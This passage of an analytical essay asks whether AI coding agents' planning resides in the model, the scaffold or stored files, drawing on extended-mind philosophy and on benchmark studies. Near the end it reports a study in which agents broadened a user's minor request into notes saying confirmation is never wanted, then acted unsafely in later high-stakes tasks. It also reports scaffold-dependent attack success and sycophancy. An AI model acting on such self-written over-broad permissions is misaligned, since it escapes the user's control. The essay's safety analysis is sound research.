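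But the systems reply shows only that the whole *might* plan when the part doesn't. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a whole that did gain an ability. Language models alone failed to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but played reasonably once a scaffold added explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose a system in which a language model suggests a plan and external critics, which are programs with a correct model of the task, check it for faults. If a critic finds a fault, the scaffold sends it back to the language model, which tries again. Because no faulty plan gets past the critics, the combined system is *sound*, meaning that every plan it produces works. They credit this to the critics and say that their design uses language models without ascribing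 any planning ability to them.

The design can't do without the model, however. It is *complete*, meaning that it finds a plan whenever there is one, only if the model eventually suggests one that works. If each suggestion has an independent chance p of being valid, the chance that at least one of k suggestions is valid is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Kambhampati and colleagues reported that about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid. If each attempt independently had a 12% chance of being valid, fifteen attempts would produce at least one valid plan 85% of the time. But real attempts aren't independent, and on some problems the model may have no chance of producing a valid plan, in which case even a perfect critic would reject every attempt.

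Their evidence that models can't plan is now out of date. A key result was that GPT-4 solved 34% of block-stacking problems but only 4% when misleading names replaced the ordinary ones, which suggested that it was recalling plans rather than working them out. Corrêa and colleagues say that the latest models overturn that conclusion. Obscuring the names still lowered the models' scores, but Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive with the best conventional planning programs. The point about guarantees still holds. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) makes the same point about o1, an early reasoning model, and proposes adding external verifiers to give "the combined system" a soundness that the model lacks.

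Planning doesn't require a guarantee, since people plan holidays that go wrong. A better reason for treating the combined system as the planner is that selection, as Carlsmith and others describe it, requires both generating options and judging their outcomes. In this design, the model does most of the generating and the critics do the judging. The project's tests played a similar role for the date-parser agent, except that they judged the edit after the agent had made it. All twelve tests passed, but they were an imperfect critic because none covered two-digit years.

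### Otto's notebook

If an agent's file is part of its planning, there should be a way to tell it apart from something the agent merely looks at. Clark and Chalmers (1998) addressed this problem for people in *The extended mind*. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the role for Otto that memory plays for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. On their view, an exact double of Otto whose notebook gave 51st Street would have a different belief, although nothing inside his skin was different.

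Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case clear. They were writing about beliefs, but with small changes the features also apply to plans.

*Constant availability.* When the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it. Reasoning text and a task list meet this condition while they are in the context, because the model processes them at every step, though some products soon discard the reasoning. A memory file doesn't meet it unless the scaffold inserts the file into every request or the model reliably opens it. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, separate what an agent has stored from what is active, meaning in a position to affect the model's next output. They also point out that two things can each be active at some time without ever being active together. If ◇p means that p is active at some step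 in a given period, then

◇(p ∧ q) implies ◇p ∧ ◇q, but not the other way round.

Suppose the agent reads its plan at one step and the project's rules at a later one, after compaction has removed the plan. It could have answered a question about the plan at the first step or about the rules at the later one, but it never had both in context when choosing an action.

Text in the context is easier to access than Otto's notebook, since the model doesn't have to look it up. To read a file, the agent has to know which one to open and make a tool call, but that is no harder than what Otto has to do to use his notebook.

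*Automatic endorsement* means trusting what is stored, as Otto trusts his notebook. An agent endorses a plan in this way if it treats each step as settled and carries it out. The evidence that agents do this is mixed. In Mouseli and Moayedi's log-file task, old notes misled the model into moving locked files, which suggests too much trust, but the model also moved files that an accurate table listed as locked. Task lists probably meet this condition least well, given how often Oota and colleagues' agents departed from their own plans.

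Under the past-endorsement condition, the address must be in the notebook because Otto once consciously accepted it. Nobody knows whether a language model does anything consciously, but Clark and Chalmers doubt that this condition is essential. A weaker version requires only that the model adopted the plan when it wrote it. Task lists fit this version well, since calling the list tool is a fairly clear way to adopt a step. Reasoning text fits less well because it includes options that the model considers and rejects. Whether a file fits depends on whether an earlier session, another model or the programmer wrote it.

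The file, which most resembles a notebook, is thus the weakest on availability, and the task list is the weakest on endorsement.

Otto also differs from the agent in a way that none of the four conditions covers. He wants to see the exhibition before he opens his notebook, and he would still want to if he lost it. *Agent Lightning* describes each call to a model as a "stateless mapping" from a prompt to a response. Between calls, the model keeps no record that there is a parser to repair, so even the agent's goal is held in the text.

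This makes it odd to say that the file *extends* the agent's mind, since without the text there is no agent with this goal to extend. But it also makes the text more important to the agent than the notebook is to Otto. Otto without his notebook is still a forgetful man who wants to go to a museum, while the date-parser agent without its context and files is a set of weights that could as easily be writing a poem. The agent is more like a hospital ward where every doctor works a single shift. The doctors all have the same training and rely on the patient's chart, and the treatment plan lasts for weeks although no doctor stays. One could say that the ward has a plan, or that each doctor in turn adopts the plan in the chart.

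### Causes and constituents

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, critics of the extended mind, argue that its defenders confuse causes of thinking with parts of it. One of their examples is the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip bends as the air warms, and its bending switches the heating, which changes the air temperature. The strip and the air affect each other, but the bending happens only in the strip. Similarly, a task list might affect every step of a model's planning, and change in response to it, without being part of the planning.

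The objection counts against one of Clark and Chalmers's arguments in particular. They say that when a person and an object form a coupled system, removing the object lowers the system's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. But cutting off the electricity would lower an agent's competence too, and the power station isn't part of its planning. Similarly, if deleting a plan changes what an agent does, that shows the plan was a cause, but not that it was part of the agent's planning.

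Clark has replied that a notebook, like a single neuron, can be part of a thinking system without thinking on its own. That is fair, but it leaves open what makes something part of such a system. Adams and Aizawa's own answer is that thinking involves states whose meaning, unlike that of English words, doesn't come from convention. On that view, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's stored sentences are tools, and any real planning takes place in the model's activations, provided that the activations have meaning of the right kind.

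Robert Rupert argued in 2004 for a more modest hypothesis, that thinking is *embedded*, meaning that it depends heavily on things outside the head but doesn't include them. He thought this explained the same behaviour with less change to ordinary psychology. He also noted that human memory has characteristic patterns that notebooks lack. For example, people remember words better when they thought of the words themselves, but Otto's own phrases are no easier to find in his notebook than phrases he copied.

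Rupert later proposed that a cognitive system is a lasting, integrated set of mechanisms that contributes to many different kinds of task. The model's weights fit this description well, but a task list that exists for one afternoon doesn't, which suggests that the list is an input to the planner. The proposal doesn't favour the model alone, though, because the scaffold's loop also contributes to every task. Even the list could be part of the planner, as a passing state of the scaffold's file store, just as Inga's memory of the address is a passing state of a lasting mechanism.

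### One owner or several

Clark and Chalmers accept that in intermediate cases, whether someone has an extended belief may be indeterminate or may depend on the standards in play. Beckmann and Butlin think there may be no single correct way to count minds in language models. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model and the persona. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) treat the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance, and decline to commit to the extended mind as a claim about what minds are.

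Different purposes favour different answers. Someone who wants to know what a deployed agent can do should test the scaffolded system, since tests of the bare model would have missed the Hanabi result. If the same bad plan turns up in thousands of unrelated jobs, the weights are the thing to examine, and correcting one agent's files won't help much. But stopping one of those jobs may require changing a specific file. For questions of welfare, the right unit may be none of the five candidates. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposes the Assistant persona, not the underlying model, as the object of moral consideration. The paper instead proposes what it calls the functional self, and adds that two systems could have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for welfare.

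Some answers are still wrong, whatever anyone's purposes are. If an agent finishes a job after a context reset, no single run both made and executed the whole plan. If the programmer wrote the list, it is wrong to say that the model wrote it. Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. Adams and Aizawa would agree with Clark and Chalmers that Otto would have gone to 51st Street if his notebook had given that address, and they differ only over whether to call the entry part of his mind. But it is a factual question whether the run after the reset would have taken the same steps without the file, or whether another company's model would have taken them with it.

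## What causal evidence shows about who does the planning

When an experiment shows that changing a file changes what an agent does next, it is tempting to conclude that the file is part of the planner:

1. The text of the plan drives the agent's actions.
2. Whatever drives an agent's actions is part of its planning.
3. The text lies outside the model.
4. Therefore, some of the planning lies outside the model, and the planner is the larger system.

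Premise 1 holds for some agents and not others, so it has to be tested on the agent in question. Premise 3 is true of the trained network, because task lists and memory files are not part of its weights. It is less clear for a run, because a run includes the context. Someone who thinks the run is the planner could accept that a task list is part of the planning and still deny that the scaffolded system is the planner.

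Premise 2 is false because something can cause thinking without being part of it, as Adams and Aizawa point out. The programmer's request causes nearly everything the date-parser agent does, but it isn't part of the agent's planning. Likewise, a diversion sign can make a driver turn left without being part of the driver's planning. Limiting the premise to texts that work through their meaning, or even to texts that list steps, doesn't fix it, because drivers act on what a diversion sign means, and a sign can list three turns.

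### A two-way test

The sign affects the driver, but nothing she decides affects the sign. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a criterion that requires influence in both directions, called *mutual manipulability*. As explained by Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, a part's activity helps constitute the activity of a whole if it takes place within the whole's activity and two further conditions hold:

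- changing what the part does changes what the whole does;
- changing what the whole does changes what the part does.

One example is a mouse searching for a hidden platform in a pool of cloudy water. Interfering with its hippocampus, a brain region that maps space, changes how the mouse navigates, and making the mouse navigate changes activity in the hippocampus. The stomach is also inside the mouse, but digestion isn't related to navigation in this way.

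David Kaplan suggested in 2012 that this criterion could settle disputes like the one over Otto's notebook, because it doesn't require a definition of thinking. It gives sensible results for perception. Changing an object changes what someone sees, but interfering with their vision doesn't change the object, so by this criterion the object isn't part of seeing.

An experimenter could apply the test to a task list by replacing "Try the day-first format before the month-first format" with another step and checking whether the agent makes a different edit. She could test the other direction by giving the agent a parser with a different fault and checking whether it writes a different list. The table shows how several things in the date-parser case would probably do on the test.

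| Item | Does changing it change the agent's work? | Does changing the agent's work change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer's request | Yes | No |
| A plan that designers put in the prompt | Sometimes | No |
| A progress display that the model never reads | No | Yes |
| A list that the agent writes, consults and revises | Yes | Yes |
| The code under repair | Yes | Yes |

The last row is a problem for the criterion, because the plan is about the parser's code, which is not part of the planning. Krickel discusses similar cases as the "Challenge of Trivial Extendedness". Leg movements pass the test for finding the way out of a maze, but nobody concludes that spatial memory is partly in the legs. Krickel proposes a further condition, roughly that a cognitive component must not be specific to one behaviour. That would exclude the parser's code, but it might also exclude the list, which serves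 only one repair. The list *tool* would fit the condition better, since the agent can use it for any job.

The requirement that the part lie within the whole is harder to apply. A file is clearly part of what the scaffolded system does, but not clearly part of what a run does. We therefore have to choose a candidate planner before we can apply the test, even though the test was supposed to help us choose.

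There is also a technical objection to Craver's requirement that interventions be "ideal", which means that an experimenter who changes the whole must affect the part only by way of the whole. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that this is impossible because the whole's activity depends on the activities of its parts, so nobody can change it without also changing some of them directly. For example, giving the agent a different fault changes the repair by changing what the agent reads and writes at each step. *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) accepts that such interventions are "fat-handed" (they affect the part and the whole together) and tries to explain the relation between levels on that basis.

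Craver and colleagues revised the criterion in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*. The new version treats the activity as a process with an input and an output, and asks whether the part lies causally between them. For the date parser, this would take three experiments:

1. Give the agent the faulty parser, remove item four before it makes the edit, and see whether the repair changes.
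2. Put item four in the list of an agent that hasn't read the parser, and see whether it makes the edit.
3. Give the agent the faulty parser and see whether item four appears in its list.

The items involved also have to match from one experiment to the next. Baumgartner and Casini object that this turns being part of a process into a kind of causing, when the original aim was to tell the two apart. They also point out that something can fail the new test and still be a part. In Craver and colleagues' own example, a person can lose one kidney without losing the function, because the other compensates, but both were parts of the mechanism. An agent might likewise complete its repair after losing a list it had been using.

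Two-way influence is still better evidence than one-way influence, because it rules out the cases of the request and the progress display. But unless there is an independent reason to treat the scaffolded system as one agent, two-way influence doesn't support the conclusion that the system is the planner.

### The same effect from five authors

Suppose a run reads a line in a file with an instruction to try the day-first format first, and makes that edit. Suppose also that when an experimenter replaces the line with a rival plan, the run makes the edit 60 percentage points less often. That drop could be the same whoever wrote the line. The run executes the plan in every case, but who made the plan varies, and so do the people or organisations that would ordinarily be responsible for it.

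| Who made the plan | Who would ordinarily be responsible for it |
|---|---|
| The model, earlier in the same run | Whoever deployed the agent |
| The same model, in an earlier run | Whoever deployed the agent and let it keep notes |
| Another model | Whoever combined the two models |
| The scaffold's designers | The designers |
| An outsider who altered the file | The outsider, and perhaps whoever left the file unprotected |

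When an experimenter swaps an agent's written plan for another, the new plan comes from an outsider. If the agent follows it, that is evidence that the agent executes written plans, but not that it made the original one. Evidence about who made the original plan has to come from records of who wrote the file, or from observing what the model writes when the task changes.

A note can come from *the same model in an earlier run*, when it was working on a different task. In one experiment in *The Memory Trap*, a user told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor chore, such as deleting an old file, and the agent then wrote itself a note. One agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In later sessions with much higher stakes, agents without notes acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely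 in 66 to 81% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%, depending on the type of task.

Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said, so part of the problem came from the run that wrote the note. Part also came from the later run, which still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of cases when it received the original conversation instead of a note. In a sense, the user caused all of this without having made any plan for the later task.

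A model can also take up another model's plan or reasoning partway through. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) reports that one model could often continue another's unfinished mathematical reasoning when both came from the same family. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), the benefit of borrowed reasoning depended partly on how capable the receiving model was. A model that continues another's reasoning shares in working out the result, whereas one that carries out a finished list is mostly following a plan it didn't make.

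The scaffold's designers can decide the order of work without writing a list for the model to read. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) classifies coding agents by what drives their loop: the user in Aider, the scaffold in AutoCodeRover and the model in OpenHands. When the scaffold drives the loop, its designers have settled part of the plan before the model reads the task.

### Exchanging the model or the scaffold

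Records can show who wrote a plan, but not how much the model and the scaffold each contribute to the agent's success. To study that, researchers run *exchange experiments*, in which they keep the scaffold and change the model, or the reverse.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds and repeated many runs unchanged. On 45 hard software repairs, the outcome changed for 13% of tasks when a run was repeated, 13% when the scaffold changed, and 26% when the model changed. Agents also edited much the same files after a change of scaffold as they did in a repeated run.

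The exceptions depended on the model. With one model, the OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two on a larger set of tasks, but with another it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. The first difference seems to arise because OpenCode cut off long responses and didn't ask the model to continue them. This is an effect of the scaffold, but it has little to do with planning.

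Switching between scaffolds that organise planning differently can have a larger effect. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three such scaffolds on research questions that require tools: an ordinary ReAct loop, a design in which the model writes a full plan and then carries it out under a fresh prompt, and one with separate planning, acting and rating roles. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, excluding runs affected by a software fault, but only 6 for GPT-5.5. Not all of this is due to planning, because the ReAct scaffold had different tools. Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off, so the written plans may have replaced thinking that the models would normally have done.

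### DCAS: moving planning into the model

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) make the most direct attempt to separate a model's planning from its scaffold's. DCAS is software that sits between a scaffold and its usual model and redirects the scaffold's requests to any other model. This let the researchers run open models in Claude Code, which is built for Anthropic's models, without altering the scaffold.

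They began with models that other groups had fine-tuned (trained further) on records of coding agents at work. The table gives the percentage of 500 software bugs that each model fixed in four scaffolds. The other models are fine-tuned versions of the two base models.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
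| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The fine-tuned models' scores vary over a wider range than the base models'. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model one scaffold's planning habits, such as when to stop exploring and start editing, and that these habits don't suit other scaffolds. The evidence for this is mixed. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool calls. The base models' highest scores were also lower, so their scores had less room to fall. Proportionally, Qwen3-32B's score fell by 72% from its highest to its lowest, more than SERA's (51%) or Nex-N1's (69%).

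Next, the researchers had models write a plan before starting. Nebius and Nex-N1 gained 1.8 to 2.4 points in Claude Code and OpenCode, or 9 to 12 more bugs fixed out of 500. A third model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, gained 5.4 points in Claude Code and less than 2 in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. Most of these gains are too small to trust individually, since Liu and Han calculate that a single run on 445 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. But models did better with a plan in all seven comparisons, so there is probably a small benefit. Some of it may come from extra time reading the code rather than from the written plan, because the planning stage gave agents up to 500 additional turns to do so.

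The source of the plan made a larger difference. In Claude Code, Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 42.8% of the bugs with no plan, 48.2% with its own, 49.2% with one from a much larger open model, and 57.8% with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers attribute the 15-point gain over no plan entirely to the quality of Sonnet's plan. But that plan may include a diagnosis of the bug, in which case Sonnet did part of the repair as well as the planning.

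Finally, they tried to train Qwen3-Coder-30B to plan. They collected 576 successful repairs in which GLM-4.7 wrote a plan in Claude Code and then followed it. After training on both stages, Qwen3-Coder-30B had the following repair rates.

| Scaffold | Before training, no plan | Before training, own plan | After training, no plan | After training, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8 | 48.2 | 52.8 | 55.8 |
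| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 42.4 |

The trained model did better in Claude Code without a plan than it had previously with one. A version trained only on the planning stage reached 53.8% without a plan and gained nothing from writing one. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the model had absorbed habits it no longer needed to write out as a list.

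The improvement transferred only weakly to the two scaffolds the model hadn't trained in. The researchers report gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent, but those figures compare the trained model writing a plan with the untrained model working without one. When both write a plan, the gains are 2.0 and 5.2. The researchers acknowledge that they had no control group trained on the repairs without the planning stage, so the model may have just learned from successful repairs. If they are right about planning, training can shift work from a written plan to the model's weights, and the part of an agent that does the planning may change while its scaffold looks the same.

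### Why a large effect doesn't divide the credit

Suppose two models each attempt the same tasks in two scaffolds, one of which keeps a task list. These success rates are invented:

| | No list | List |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 30% |
| Model B | 30% | 80% |

Moving from model A without a list to model B with one adds 60 points. If we change the model first, the model adds 10 points and the list then adds 50. If we change the list first, the list adds 10 and the model adds 50. Neither order is the correct one. The *interaction*, which measures how much the effect of the list depends on the model, is

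(80 − 30) − (30 − 20) = 40 points

Those 40 points come from having model B and the list together, so they can't be divided between the two. If model B had scored 40% with the list, the interaction would be zero, and each change would add 10 points regardless of which was made first.

In real agents, the effect of a written task list can depend on the model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* removed a scaffold's task list together with the instructions and reminders about it. The success rate of the weakest of four models, Nemotron-3 30B, fell from 25.2% to 13.6% on software repairs, and the share of its runs that ended without a single edit rose from 28% to 69%. The largest Nemotron model's success rate went from 65.8% to 67.8%, not a significant difference. The list kept the weak model working, while for the two strongest models it mainly lowered the cost of repairs.

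Interactions can also be small. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, divides an agent's ability θ into effects of the model, the scaffold and the particular pair:

θ = μ (model) + γ (scaffold) + δ (pair)

Across 166 runs on a public leaderboard, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models had run in only one scaffold, so the data couldn't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to compare, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. Bulut warns that these shares aren't causal effects, because teams choose models and scaffolds together.

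These shares also describe differences *between* agents, not what each part contributes to a single agent. If every team used the same scaffold, the scaffold's share would be zero, although no agent could edit a file without it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, the scaffold 0.3% and the task itself 32%. These percentages don't measure how much of the work the model did, and they are even weaker evidence of how much of the planning it did.

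### What to test when assessing risk

Interactions between the model and the scaffold matter for safety because a developer may test a model in one scaffold and customers may use it in another. *HarnessRisk* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can make attacks on the same model succeed more than four times as often, and that it changes which model is safest. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports that safety depends more on the scaffold for stronger models, which may cause harm on a task in one scaffold but not in another, while weaker models often cause harm in all of them.

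Averages can hide these differences. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models directly and in three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, that scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Some of this probably comes from the test rather than the models, because the scaffold often removed the multiple-choice options from the question.

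*Boiling the Frog* (2026) concludes that an agent's safety is a property of the model, scaffold and environment together. That is a good reason to test each combination before deploying it. Testing models is still useful, because the same weights may run in thousands of scaffolds, including ones that don't exist yet, and no developer can test them all. Testing a model in several very different scaffolds can at least show which of its tendencies persist across them.

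An assessment also has to include the agent's files. The agents in *The Memory Trap* rarely acted unsafely without their notes, so they would have looked very safe in a test with empty memory, and deleting the notes would probably remove most of the danger. For other agents, the plan might still be in the context or a summary after the file is deleted, or the model might produce it again from the same request. To find out, an assessor could delete the file, start a fresh session on the same task, and compare the agent's behaviour with that of an agent that never had the file. If both take the harmful steps, the problem isn't in the file, and the next things to change are the request, the scaffold and the model.
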